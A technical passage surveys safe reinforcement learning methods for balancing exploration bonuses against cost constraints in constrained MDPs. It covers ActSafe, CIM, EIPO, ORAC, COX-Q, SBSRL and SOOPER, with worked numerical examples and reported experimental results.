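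The other result is that, after enough episodes, the agent can find a policy whose task return is within ε of the best available. "Best available" here means the best policy the agent could reach from S_0 in a given number of expansions if it knew the costs to within ε. The agent never tries a better policy, even a safe one, if no chain of certifiable policies leads to it. The sufficient number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε² and as the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling T multiplies it by at least 64.

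The starting policies give the agent something to run at the outset, when the worst-case cost of almost every policy may exceed the budget. They also determine which parts of the policy space the agent can ever reach. As and colleagues suggest getting these policies from a simulator or from demonstrations.

The theorem does not fully apply to the practical version. It assumes the final policy is chosen by its worst-case reward, whereas the practical task phase uses the most favourable plausible model. It also assumes smooth dynamics and well-calibrated uncertainty, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

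### How ActSafe did in practice

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on a pendulum and a cart-pole with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies σ in closed form. The agents explored for ten episodes and then planned how to swing the pole up. ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version without pessimism, which checked the cost only under the average model, incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint. Pessimism made ActSafe's exploration safe in these tests, but it also left ActSafe with a lower task reward than either of the other methods.

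For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and added a multiple of the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost. This version has no safe starting policies, so it begins with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps each) in which the agent collects data without penalties for unsafe behaviour. They argue that a network with random weights cannot be safe without prior knowledge, and that the warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data. For a real robot, though, the first 200 episodes may well be the dangerous ones, so someone would have to supervise them or run them in a simulator. The researchers also tried replacing the warm-up with a simulator. They trained an agent for 300,000 steps in one environment, then moved it to another with different motors and floor friction. Without pessimism and ActSafe's constraint solver,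 the move was not always safe.

After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three earlier safe learning methods on robot navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three versions with sparse rewards, ActSafe did much better than a greedy agent that pursued only the task reward, and broke the constraint once.

The most direct test of the additive design used a cart-pole with a sparse reward. One baseline, OPTIMISTIC, received the model's uncertainty as an exploration bonus. Only ActSafe and OPTIMISTIC found useful policies; a greedy agent and one that explored with random actions did not. ActSafe did better than OPTIMISTIC, which supports a separate exploration phase. But this is one task, and a different bonus weight might have narrowed the gap.

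After a million steps of exploration on the same cart-pole, ActSafe had learned the dynamics well enough to succeed, but OPAX, which was free to explore unsafe states, had not. OPAX succeeded with another 250,000 steps. As and colleagues think the constraint helped by keeping the agent in a smaller region, where it found the rewarding states sooner. The same constraint would have prevented the agent from finding a reward in a region it could not certify as safe.

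### A barrier in place of a multiplier

The image-based version of ActSafe does not learn a multiplier. It uses a log-barrier solver, which in its simplest form maximises:

J(π) + κ log(d − J_c(π))

Here J is the objective of the current phase and κ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget from below. Its slope gives a penalty of κ/(d − J_c) per unit of cost. With d = 25 and κ = 1, the penalty is 0.2 at a cost of 20 and 10 at a cost of 24.9. This penalty rises before the agent goes over budget, whereas a learned multiplier rises only afterwards. But the barrier is defined only for policies that are already within budget, which is another reason the starting policies matter.

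When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with an augmented Lagrangian, a variant of the multiplier method, the agent no longer satisfied the constraints throughout learning, even after the same warm-up. The barrier version earned slightly less reward. (In the Gaussian-process experiments, they used neither and put a large fixed penalty on predicted violations.) So we cannot attribute ActSafe's low costs to the separate phase alone. The solver and pessimism also contributed, and a designer could combine both with an additive bonus.

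### Knowing when to stop exploring

A separate phase does not stop the agent from using its safety budget on useless novelty. During expansion, ActSafe ignores the task reward, so if the ledge and the shortcut are equally uncertain, it does not favour either. With a separate phase, though, this behaviour ends after a number of episodes that the designer has to choose.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) describe an agent that first certifies a region of states as safe and then maximises reward inside it. Their safety requirement is stricter than a CMDP's because every state must meet a safety threshold. The agent must also be able to return from any state it certifies. To expand the region, it considers the states that might reveal new safe states and visits those whose safety is most uncertain.

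Without a stopping rule, this agent keeps exploring until it knows the boundary of the safe region precisely, even if no better reward lies beyond it. Wachi and Sui's stopping rule checks whether expanding the region further could increase reward. It assigns the lowest plausible reward to each state certified as safe and the highest plausible reward to each uncertified state that might still be safe. If the best plan under those rewards still never leaves the certified region, exploration stops. A more practical variant also takes into account how likely the uncertified states are to be safe.

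The stopping rule was tested in a simulated Mars landscape, built from real elevation data, where slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. None of the methods took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the method earned 0.49 of the reward earned by an agent that knew the rewards and hazards from the start. The stopping rule raised this to 0.78, and its practical variant to 0.81. An earlier method that pursued reward while it expanded the safe region earned 0.59. Strictly separate phases therefore earned less than pursuing both aims at once, unless the agent had a rule for ending exploration early.

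Wachi and Sui keep the novelty bonus in the task phase. Their agent values each certified state at the upper end of its plausible rewards, which amounts to a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus cannot lead the agent into danger because certification has already removed the dangerous states from its choices. An additive bonus may therefore be harmless once another mechanism has ensured safety.

### Task performance as the constraint

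*CIM* keeps both rewards in play throughout training but treats them differently. The agent maximises the bonus, and the task reward becomes a requirement:

max J_i(π) over all policies π, subject to J_r(π) ≥ R

R is the lowest task return the designer will accept. This constraint needs a multiplier of its own, which we can call ν to keep it apart from λ. The Lagrangian is:

J_i(π) + ν(J_r(π) − R)

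Dividing by ν does not change which policy is best. The result is:

J_r(π) + (1/ν)J_i(π) − R

Apart from the constant R, this is the additive objective with β = 1/ν. The bonus weight has become the inverse of a multiplier, and the algorithm can learn it as it would learn a price for cost:

ν ← max(0, ν − η(J_r(π) − R))

When the task return is below R, ν rises and the bonus loses weight, while a return above R gives the bonus more weight. *CIM* sets this weight, β, to 1/max(ν, 1) so that it never exceeds 1, even when ν is near zero.

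The designer still has to choose R. *CIM* sets it to α times the return of the previous policy, with α slightly above 1. Before the agent has found any reward, the return and the target are both zero, so ν does not move and the agent keeps exploring. Afterwards the target is always a little out of reach. With α = 1.1, η = 0.1 and a steady return of 1, ν rises by 0.01 per update, and after 900 updates it has gone from 1 to 10. The bonus weight has then fallen from 1 to 0.1. This solves the problem that state entropy never fades by itself. (The paper's text has the multiplier shrinking towards zero at this stage, but under its own update rule the multiplier grows and its inverse shrinks.)

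A fixed sum and a two-phase schedule are both special cases of this scheme. If the step size is zero, ν never changes and β is constant. If ν is zero for the first N updates and then jumps to infinity, the agent first explores without a task and then ignores novelty.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, set R to the best return so far instead. An agent that stays at its record keeps its current bonus weight, and one that falls below it loses some. They compared this with a constant weight of 1 on four sparse-reward tasks, using a nearest-neighbour bonus:

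| Task | Constant weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.27 | 1 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Humanoid stand-up | 0.18 | 1 |
| Grid world | 0.01 | 1 |

The numbers are average task rewards per episode after training. Some of the gap may be due to a poor choice of constant, since 1 may not be the best fixed weight. In a maze task, Zheng and colleagues also found that the learned weight did better than linear and exponential decay. With the constant weight and with linear decay, the agent began to reach the target early in training but then lost the ability because the bonus distracted it.

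A learned weight cannot help if the bonus never leads the agent to the reward. *CIM* added its multiplier to other curiosity bonuses and improved several of them, but the multiplier did not help one that explored too poorly on the ant task.

EIPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, gets its target from a second policy. One policy, π_mix, maximises the task reward plus the bonus, and the other, π_task, maximises the task reward alone. The constraint is that π_mix must do as well at the task as π_task does. The Lagrangian is then:

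(1 + ν)J_r(π_mix) + J_i(π_mix) − νJ_r(π_task)

Dividing by 1 + ν gives a bonus weight of 1/(1 + ν), which is at most 1 without any cap. The algorithm alternates between two stages. In one, π_task collects the data and the algorithm updates π_mix. In the other, π_mix collects the data and the algorithm updates π_task. The algorithm updates ν at the end of each stage that improves π_mix. This target measures the right thing, which is whether the bonus is currently reducing the agent's task reward, but it requires training a second policy.

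### Adding a safety multiplier

None of these three methods has a safety cost, and none of the three papers tests a task multiplier and a safety multiplier together. The three-route example at least shows what could go wrong. If we add the cost constraint to the problem in *CIM*, with a multiplier μ, the Lagrangian becomes:

J_i(π) + ν(J_r(π) − R) − μ(J_c(π) − d)

Dividing by ν as before gives, apart from constants:

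J_r(π) + (1/ν)J_i(π) − (μ/ν)J_c(π)

The penalty per unit of cost, measured in task reward, is now μ/ν. When the agent falls behind on its task, ν rises, so both the bonus and the cost penalty shrink relative to task reward. The multiplier μ then has to rise to restore the penalty.

This does no harm in the long run if the agent can meet both requirements. With d = 0.2 and R = 1, the best policy takes the shortcut in 20% of episodes and each of the other two routes in 40%. The multipliers settle at ν = 2 and μ = 8, so the bonus weight is 1/2 and the penalty is 4 per unit of cost.

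But the target in *CIM* is always above the current return, so the agent can never satisfy it for long. As ν grows, the agent stops taking the corridor, and it is indifferent between the shortcut and the known route when μ = 4 + 2ν. So μ must rise by 2 whenever ν rises by 1, but μ rises only while the agent is over budget. With α = 1.1 and equal step sizes, the agent eventually takes the shortcut in two episodes out of three, at an average cost of 0.67 against a budget of 0.2. Making the step size for μ ten times larger lowers the cost to about 0.23, which is still over budget.

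The remedy is to leave the cost term out of the division and learn its price directly in units of task reward:

J_r(π) + (1/ν)J_i(π) − λJ_c(π)

Now a rise in ν weakens only the bonus, and λ can settle at 2, its optimal value without a bonus. Once λ has settled, the average cost cannot stay above the budget, because a lasting excess would raise λ again. The two Lagrangians have the same solution when both requirements are achievable, so a designer could not tell from the problem statement that one of them leads to persistently exceeding the budget.

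The target can also be a return that only an unsafe policy can reach. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut in every episode early in training, before λ has risen. It earns a task return of 3, while the best policy within budget earns 1.4. Zheng and colleagues' rule then makes 3 the permanent target. The agent can never match it safely, so ν keeps rising and the bonus shrinks even if there is more to discover. A designer could avoid this by setting the target using only the returns of policies that met the budget.

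EIPO would have the same difficulty if π_task had no cost constraint, and because π_task also collects data, it would actually exceed the cost limit while doing so. The two policies also could not share one multiplier. In the example, π_task needs a multiplier of 2, while π_mix needs a multiplier of 5 when the bonus has its full weight. With a multiplier of 5, π_task would never take the shortcut.

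## The case for exploring without a bonus in the objective

A learned bonus weight still leaves novelty in the objective of the policy that the designer will deploy. Some researchers argue that novelty does not belong there, because exploration concerns which data the agent collects. They say a designer can instead put exploration in the behaviour policy or in a constraint, and let the learned policy maximise r − λc. The designer would then have no β to tune against λ and no bonus to remove at the end of training.

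### Shifting actions towards the uncertain ones

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) puts exploration in the behaviour policy. Its algorithm, ORAC, builds on worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which constrains the conditional value at risk, or tail cost. This is the average cost over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5%, instead of over all of them. WCSAC trains the learned policy as usual, and the behaviour policy is the same policy with its actions shifted.

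To find the shift, ORAC trains several reward critics and several cost critics, and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. It then computes an upper estimate of reward and a lower estimate of tail cost:

Q̂_r(s, a) = average of the reward critics + b_r × their standard deviation

Q̂_c(s, a) = average of the cost critics − b_c × their standard deviation

The constants b_r and b_c set how optimistic the agent is. Suppose two reward critics predict 4 and 6 for an action, and two cost critics predict 3 and 5. With b_r = 3 and b_c = 2, the agent estimates the action's reward as 8 and its cost as 2. If both reward critics had predicted 5 and both cost critics had predicted 4, the estimates would be 5 and 4. For cost, ORAC makes this correction at each quantile of the predicted distribution and then averages the worst quantiles.

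ORAC combines the two estimates into the score Q̂_r − λ̄Q̂_c, where the weight on cost is:

λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q̂_c))

With λ = 2 and d = 5, a tail cost of 4 gives a cost weight of 1, and a tail cost of 7 gives a cost weight of 4. The behaviour policy therefore gives reward more relative weight when it appears to have unused budget. The formula subtracts an amount of cost from λ, which is measured in reward per unit of cost, so the result depends on the units chosen for cost.

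Finally, ORAC computes the gradient g of the score at the learned policy's average action a_T and moves in that direction:

a_E = a_T + δΣg / √(gᵀΣg)

The matrix Σ contains the variances of the learned policy's actions. For a one-dimensional action, the shift is exactly δ standard deviations. McCarthy and colleagues start with δ = 4 and reduce it steadily to 0, so by the end of training the two policies are identical.

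The learned policy's update contains no novelty term, but exploration can still affect its multiplier, λ. The dual update averages the cost critic over stored states, which the behaviour policy collected. If many of those states are risky, λ can rise even though the learned policy would seldom visit them.

### A maze with a guard

The best evidence for ORAC comes from a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long path always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the budget of 5, but the worst 5% of episodes on that path cost 20. An agent that constrains its tail cost should take the long path.

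Ordinary SAC with a multiplier took the short path in every run. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs and did not reach the goal by either path in the rest. ORAC found the long path in every run. When the guard was present in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC's success rate fell to 30% and ORAC's to 80%. McCarthy and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimating the long path's cost, which made its policy too conservative to take that path.

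The gains were smaller on two robot navigation tasks and on CityLearn, where the agent manages a building's energy use and has to prepare for power cuts:

| Task and budget | Tail | Reward, WCSAC / ORAC | Mean cost, WCSAC / ORAC | Tail cost, WCSAC / ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | worst 50% | 33.8 / 34.2 | 5.0 / 4.9 | 8.7 / 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | worst 25% | 32.1 / 32.8 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 10.6 / 10.0 |
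| PointButton1, 10 | worst 50% | 14.2 / 13.9 | 6.7 / 5.4 | 11.9 / 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 10 | worst 25% | 10.1 / 11.2 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 11.4 / 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 720 | worst 5% | −1,418 / −1,299 | 623 / 630 | 700 / 703 |

Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. They also describe the learned policy after training. McCarthy and colleagues do not report the cost that the behaviour policy incurs while collecting data, and they acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

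### Limiting what the behaviour policy spends

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm designed to control that cost. COX-Q uses the same kind of optimistic shift but chooses its direction and length separately.

The direction depends on whether the predicted cost is within budget. If it is, the behaviour policy shifts towards higher reward. (The paper's text gives this rule, but its pseudocode also subtracts λ times the cost gradient here.) If the predicted cost is over budget, COX-Q follows the combined gradient g_r − λg_c, provided that doing so would neither lower reward nor raise cost. Otherwise, it takes the nearest direction that meets both conditions.

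Suppose a robot controls its forward speed and steering, with equal variance in each. More speed raises predicted reward by 3 per unit and predicted cost by 1. More steering raises predicted reward by 1 and does not affect cost. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is (2, 1), so a robot that is already over budget would speed up. COX-Q removes the speed component, leaving (0, 1), so the robot explores only by steering. With λ = 4, the combined gradient is (−1, 1), which would lower reward. COX-Q changes it to (−0.4, 1.2), which lowers cost without changing reward. The correction therefore limits excessive caution as well as recklessness.

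The length of the shift depends on the average cost estimate, without optimism. If the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the chosen direction adds 4 per unit, the shift can be at most 0.5. If the predicted cost is already over budget and the direction would raise it further, the behaviour policy does not shift.

COX-Q also adjusts its trust region, which is the furthest that the behaviour policy may depart from the learned one. It compares the budget with the cost of recent data, widening the region when there is budget to spare and narrowing it when there is not. (The published formula has the opposite sign and would widen the region when cost is too high, but the description and the reported training costs fit the version given here.)

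All of these rules depend on the critics, but learning tends to favour actions whose reward the critics overestimate and whose cost they underestimate. COX-Q counters this with truncated quantile critics. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles for the total reward or cost, and COX-Q pools and sorts the quantiles from all the critics. It then discards some of the highest reward quantiles and some of the lowest cost quantiles, and uses the rest as a training target.

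### Lower training cost, but not from exploring

Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on simulated robots with a speed limit. It kept training costs below the budget, while other methods exceeded it on at least one robot. (The paper gives this budget as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix.) On five navigation tasks with a budget of 10, its returns matched or beat those of the other off-policy methods. Its training cost exceeded 10 early on, when the critics still underestimated cost, but ended below it.

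They then trained cars to overtake, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction. These are the totals over the three scenarios, with one training run per method in each and 6,000 test drives in all:

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Test collisions | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC with truncated quantile critics | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
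| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

CPPOPID learns only from data that its current policy collected. SACLag and CAL reuse old data and have a multiplier, but they don't explore optimistically. COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as the ORAC variant, and far fewer test drives that timed out. CAL had even fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q, but almost twice as many test collisions.

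The driving tests can't establish whether exploration caused COX-Q's low number of test collisions, because they included no version with the same critics and no optimistic shift. Li and colleagues ran that comparison on the robot tasks, where the critics accounted for most of the improvement in returns. On the speed-limit tasks, both kinds of exploration raised training cost, and COX-Q kept the increase within budget. On the navigation tasks, neither kind made much difference.

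### Requiring each episode to be informative

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a constraint instead of a separate behaviour policy. Their algorithm, SBSRL, learns a model of the dynamics. It represents its uncertainty with M sampled models f_1 to f_M, each a different guess at how the world works. Before every episode, it chooses a policy by solving:

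max over π of J_r(π, f̄), subject to J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m, and J_σ(π, f̄) ≥ h

The model f̄ is the average prediction, J_σ is the uncertainty summed over an episode, and h is the minimum uncertainty the agent must encounter. The margin Δ allows for the difference between the sampled models and the real world.

The cost constraint has to hold in every sampled model. With a budget of 8 and a margin of 0.5, the agent rejects a policy whose predicted costs are 5, 6.5 and 7.8, because the last exceeds 7.5, even though the average is only 6.4. In theory, with enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. The agent does not know which one, so it satisfies the constraint in all of them. This gives a high-probability guarantee that every episode's policy has an expected cost of at most d. Like the guarantee for ActSafe, it requires an initial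 policy known to be safe.

In the three-route example, suppose each route's uncertainty equals its earlier bonus, which was 0 for the known route, 2 for the side corridor and 4 for the shortcut. The best policy within the cost budget takes the shortcut in one episode out of five, so it already encounters 0.8 units of uncertainty on average. Any h up to 0.8 therefore leaves the policy unchanged. With h = 1.2, the agent must also take the corridor in one episode out of five, and its task return falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

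The constraint also keeps this agent off the ledge, the risky fourth route with no task reward. For each extra unit of uncertainty, the agent gives up half a unit of task reward if it uses the corridor and three quarters if it replaces the shortcut with the ledge. As the agent collects data, the uncertainties shrink until no safe policy can reach 1.2. SBSRL then drops the exploration constraint and returns the best safe policy for the task, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

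Vignola and colleagues describe this as "eliminating the need for explicit exploration bonuses". That is true of the problem statement, but the constraint has its own multiplier. In the example with h = 1.2, that multiplier is 1/2, and the optimal cost multiplier λ* rises from 2 to 4, exactly as it would with a bonus of β = 1/2. Unlike a bonus, the constraint has no effect when the task policy is informative enough. The published code is even closer to a bonus. It subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit by which J_σ falls short of h, which amounts to rewarding uncertainty up to a cap.

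### What the exploration constraint achieved

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole, using 30 sampled models and five runs per task. The final rewards were about −185 on the pendulum and −275 on the cart-pole, and the agent never exceeded the cost budget. A version that checked cost only under the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration. These experiments drew a new random prediction at every time step, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. Sampling whole models, as in the theorem, gave rewards of −190 and −275, also without exceeding the budget.

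A version with five neural networks, started from previously collected data, stayed within budget on five simulated robot tasks. After learning from 25,000 recorded transitions, it also stayed within budget on a real remote-controlled race car in three training runs of 75 episodes each.

The designer still has to choose h. The theory gives a formula for h, but the value is hard to estimate in practice, so Vignola and colleagues tuned it by hand. When h was too large, no policy could satisfy the constraint and the agent stopped exploring early. When h was very small, learning took longer.

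### A bonus with a safe policy to fall back on

Much the same research group has also defended the opposite choice. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, put a bonus in the reward but remove the multiplier. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data, which they call the prior policy. The exploring policy proposes each action. The agent takes it only if:

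cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy < d

If the budget is 8 and the cost so far is 5, the agent can go ahead when the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 2.5. If the estimate is 3.5, the total would be 8.5, so the prior policy takes over. The actual rule also discounts later costs. If the prior policy is safe and the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, every episode's policy satisfies the constraint with high probability.

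Uncertainty enters SOOPER in two places. It raises the cost estimate in the rule above, and it raises the reward when the agent plans in its learned model:

r + (λ_explore + λ_expand)‖σ‖

Despite their names, these two λs are weights on the bonuses, not multipliers on the cost. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would then earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can do better by itself. The bonus is never weighed against a multiplier, and the safety guarantee holds whatever the bonus's weight. But the agent can still use up its cost budget seeking novelty, as it can in the additive design.

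The weight still affects how well the agent learns. In a cart-pole task, the agent explored too little when the weight was small and too much when it was large. Vignola and colleagues cite this kind of sensitivity as a reason to prefer a constraint.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two standard CMDP solvers. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within budget on all five simulated tasks. On the real race car, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five runs without exceeding the budget. Vignola and colleagues later reported that SBSRL also stayed safe and earned more reward than SOOPER on their simulated tasks. That comparison favours the constraint over the bonus, although the two algorithms also handle safety differently.

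### How sparse were the rewards?

These experiments would show that a bonus is unnecessary only if the agents had to find a reward that random actions would miss. Most agents did not have to, because they got useful feedback long before they succeeded. The navigation robots and the race car earned reward for progress towards the goal, the driving agents earned it for each metre travelled, and the robots with a speed limit earned it for moving. In the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the penalty shrank as the pole approached its target.

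The guarded maze is the exception. The agent loses 1 point on each of the first 32 steps, whichever way it moves, and gains 16 at the goal, so these rewards don't guide it toward the goal. But McCarthy and colleagues also placed a reward of 1 in the upper right corner to encourage agents to explore the long path, because agents in early experiments did not explore it enough. This added reward is an exploration bonus, even though a person chose its location. WCSAC had the same bonus and still failed often, so the maze results show that ORAC's optimism is useful, but not that it would have been enough without the bonus.

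Wendl and colleagues made one navigation task harder by halving the radius of the goal, though the task still rewarded progress. Agents that started from the prior policy learned the task. Agents that learned from scratch, including a version of SOOPER that used the prior policy only for safety, did not learn it within 200 episodes. In this task, a good starting policy mattered more than the method of exploration.

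### Optimism about one action and a bonus many steps away

Suppose a goal is at the end of a corridor 50 steps long and the agent has never received any reward. ORAC and COX-Q choose a direction from the gradient of the critics' estimates at the current state and action. The reward critics have been trained only on zero rewards, so in familiar states their estimates are all about zero and the gradient is close to zero. In unfamiliar states their estimates may differ, but mostly because the critics started from different random weights, so the differences give no information about where the goal is.

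Something like this may have happened in the navigation tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that exploration made little difference there partly because the large rewards and the costs were rare, which left most of the exploration gradients near zero and their direction largely random.

Critics trained towards a shared target can agree about a familiar state even if it leads somewhere unfamiliar. A critic learns the value of a state partly from its estimate for the next state. If each critic relied only on its own estimates, uncertainty at the end of the corridor would spread backwards one step at a time. But standard SAC trains both of its reward critics towards the same target, and COX-Q pools the quantiles of all its critics. Li and colleagues name pooling as their method's main limitation, since it may suppress the differences that are supposed to measure uncertainty.

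This is the main reply in favour of a bonus. A bonus is a reward, so a critic adds it up over future steps:

Q_i(s, a) = i(s, a) + γ × (expected Q_i at the next state and action)

With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 50 steps away adds 0.61 to the value of heading towards it. With γ = 0.975, which Li and colleagues use for navigation, it adds 0.28. Either amount is enough to lead an agent through 50 familiar states if nothing nearer is worth more. An agent without a model must first reach the edge of the unfamiliar region by chance, because it can learn only from bonuses it has received. After that, the bonus repeatedly brings it back to the edge, and each visit is another chance to go a little further. An agent with a model can plan a route to uncertain states it has never visited.

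SOOPER and SBSRL both take later steps into account. SOOPER's planner adds up a bonus over the whole simulated episode. SBSRL constrains the uncertainty summed over an episode, and its neural-network version trains a critic for that sum. The objection therefore applies to ORAC and COX-Q, but not to every method that keeps novelty out of the objective.

None of these four papers tests action-level optimism against a bonus on a CMDP with truly sparse reward. The sparse cart-pole test by As and colleagues comes closest, but none of its agents was optimistic about single actions the way ORAC is.

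A designer could combine the two ideas by training a separate critic for the bonus and using it only in the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy would shift its actions along the gradient of Q_r + βQ_i − λ̄Q_c, while the learned policy kept maximising r − λc. COX-Q's limit on the length of the shift would still apply, since it depends only on predicted cost.

The trust region would be harder to maintain. It keeps the behaviour policy close to the learned one, so that the critics train on actions the learned policy might take. To cross a 50-step corridor where the learned policy gains nothing, the behaviour policy must depart from it for 50 steps in a row. A trust region wide enough to allow this would leave the agent with less data about the learned policy's behaviour and costs.

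## How large the bonus should be relative to the multiplier

Any policy trained with a curiosity bonus and a multiplier is optimized for r + βi − λc, whether the designer deploys it or only uses it to collect data. The designer sets the bonus weight β, and the dual update sets the multiplier λ. A β that explores well without a budget may not work well once the budget is switched on and λ adapts.

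That procedure would mislead the designer in the three-route example. Without a budget, the shortcut scores 3 + 4β, which is higher than the corridor's 2β and the known route's 1 at every β. A sweep over β would therefore show a task return of 3 throughout and no sign that a large bonus does harm. But with the budget of 0.2, any β above 1/2 cuts the task return from 1.4 to 0.6, because the corridor replaces the known route.

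Tuning the multiplier first doesn't work either. The optimal multiplier λ* is 2 without a bonus and 5 with β = 1. If λ starts at 0 and the dual step size is 0.1, each update raises λ by 0.08 while the agent keeps taking the shortcut, so λ reaches 2 after 25 updates and 5 after 63. A starting value, step size or upper limit that suited the task reward may therefore be wrong once there is a bonus.

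### A ceiling on the optimal multiplier

Many algorithms keep λ below a fixed cap, partly because their convergence proofs need one and partly to stop a run of bad cost estimates from making the agent give up on the task. The cap has to be above λ*, so the designer needs an upper bound on λ*.

The Slater margin ξ limits λ* in the same way as it does without a bonus, but with J_β = J_r + βJ_i in place of J_r. At λ*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than π_β, the best policy for J_β within the budget, whose Lagrangian there equals J_β(π_β). For a policy π̄ whose expected cost is d − ξ, this means:

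J_β(π̄) + λ*ξ ≤ J_β(π_β)

Rearranging gives:

λ* ≤ (J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̄)) / ξ

The designer seldom knows either return, but can bound the difference between them. If each step brings a task reward between 0 and r_max and a bonus between 0 and i_max, and the agent discounts the future by γ, no two policies can differ by more than (r_max + βi_max)/(1 − γ). So:

λ* ≤ (r_max + βi_max) / (ξ(1 − γ))

Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) prove this bound for β = 0 and r_max = 1 in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*. They point out that a designer can find the largest ξ with ordinary reinforcement learning, by training an agent on the constraint alone. For r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ξ = 5, the bound is 20 without a bonus and 40 with a bonus of βi_max = 1.

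Jain and colleagues set the cap U at twice their bound on λ*. Their guarantee on constraint violations has U − λ* in the denominator, so it weakens as λ* approaches U and no longer holds once λ* reaches it. A bonus with βi_max = r_max doubles the bound on λ*, so λ* could be as large as U. The designer could choose a much larger U, but the bound on lost reward grows with U.

In the three-route example an episode is a single step, so the ceiling is 3/0.2 = 15 without a bonus and 7/0.2 = 35 with β = 1. Each is about seven times the corresponding λ*, because the ceiling uses the difference between the best and worst conceivable returns. Using actual returns gives a much tighter ceiling. With β = 1, the best policy within budget scores 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 and the corridor alone scores 2, so the ceiling is (3 − 2)/0.2 = 5, which equals λ*.

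### A cap that ignores the bonus

A designer who finds a ceiling of 15 too loose might instead train once without a bonus, see λ settle at 2, and cap it at twice that value, 4. With λ at this cap and β = 1, the shortcut scores 7 − 4 = 3, the corridor 2 and the known route 1, so the agent takes the shortcut in every episode and incurs five times the budgeted cost. Each dual update would raise λ further, but the cap prevents it.

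The agent keeps exceeding its budget until the bonus has shrunk by half, because λ* = 3 + 2β falls to the cap of 4 only at β = 1/2. If that takes 1,000 episodes, the agent incurs a total cost of 1,000 against a budget of 200. The problem may not be obvious from the training curves, because a λ stuck at its cap looks much like one that has converged.

The looser cap of 30, twice the ceiling for the task reward, would have been safe here for any β below 13.5. So this crude bound has some practical value, though it is far from λ*.

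Some published experiments cap λ at a low value. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with three baselines whose λ starts at 0 and cannot exceed 2. On a simulated running robot with a cost budget of 450, two of the baselines ended with average costs of about 515 and 519. The third finished at 369, so a cap of 2 did not rule out compliance on that robot. Yang and colleagues attribute violations of this kind to multipliers that react too slowly, but a cap below λ* would also keep cost above the budget. Only the curves of λ could show which explanation is right. A curiosity bonus, which none of these baselines had, would have made the cap more likely to bind.

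### Rescaling the update

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, are best known for controlling λ over time with rules from control engineering. They also make two changes to the policy update that bear on its scale. The simpler one divides the objective by 1 + λ:

(J_r − λJ_c) / (1 + λ)

When the multiplier λ is large, the objective has a large gradient unless it is divided by 1 + λ, and a single update can change the policy so much that learning becomes unstable. After the division, the weights on reward and cost are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. With λ = 5, they are 1/6 and 5/6.

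With a bonus, dividing by 1 + λ no longer makes the weights sum to 1, because the bonus adds a weight of β/(1 + λ). Early in training, with λ = 0 and β = 3, the weights sum to 4. Dividing by 1 + β + λ instead would restore the total to 1. Either division can remedy unstable steps, but neither changes the relative size of β and λ or which policy scores best, so neither would help an agent whose λ is stuck at a cap of 4.

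The other change deals with relative size directly. Suppose two CMDPs are identical except that one pays ρ times as much reward. The best policy is the same in both, but λ* is ρ times as large, so the starting value of λ and every step size in its update rule must also grow by a factor of ρ to get the same learning curve. To avoid this retuning, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by a factor that they recompute during training. Calling it w, since β already has a meaning here, the update direction is:

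(1 − u)∇J_r − u w ∇J_c, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and w = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖

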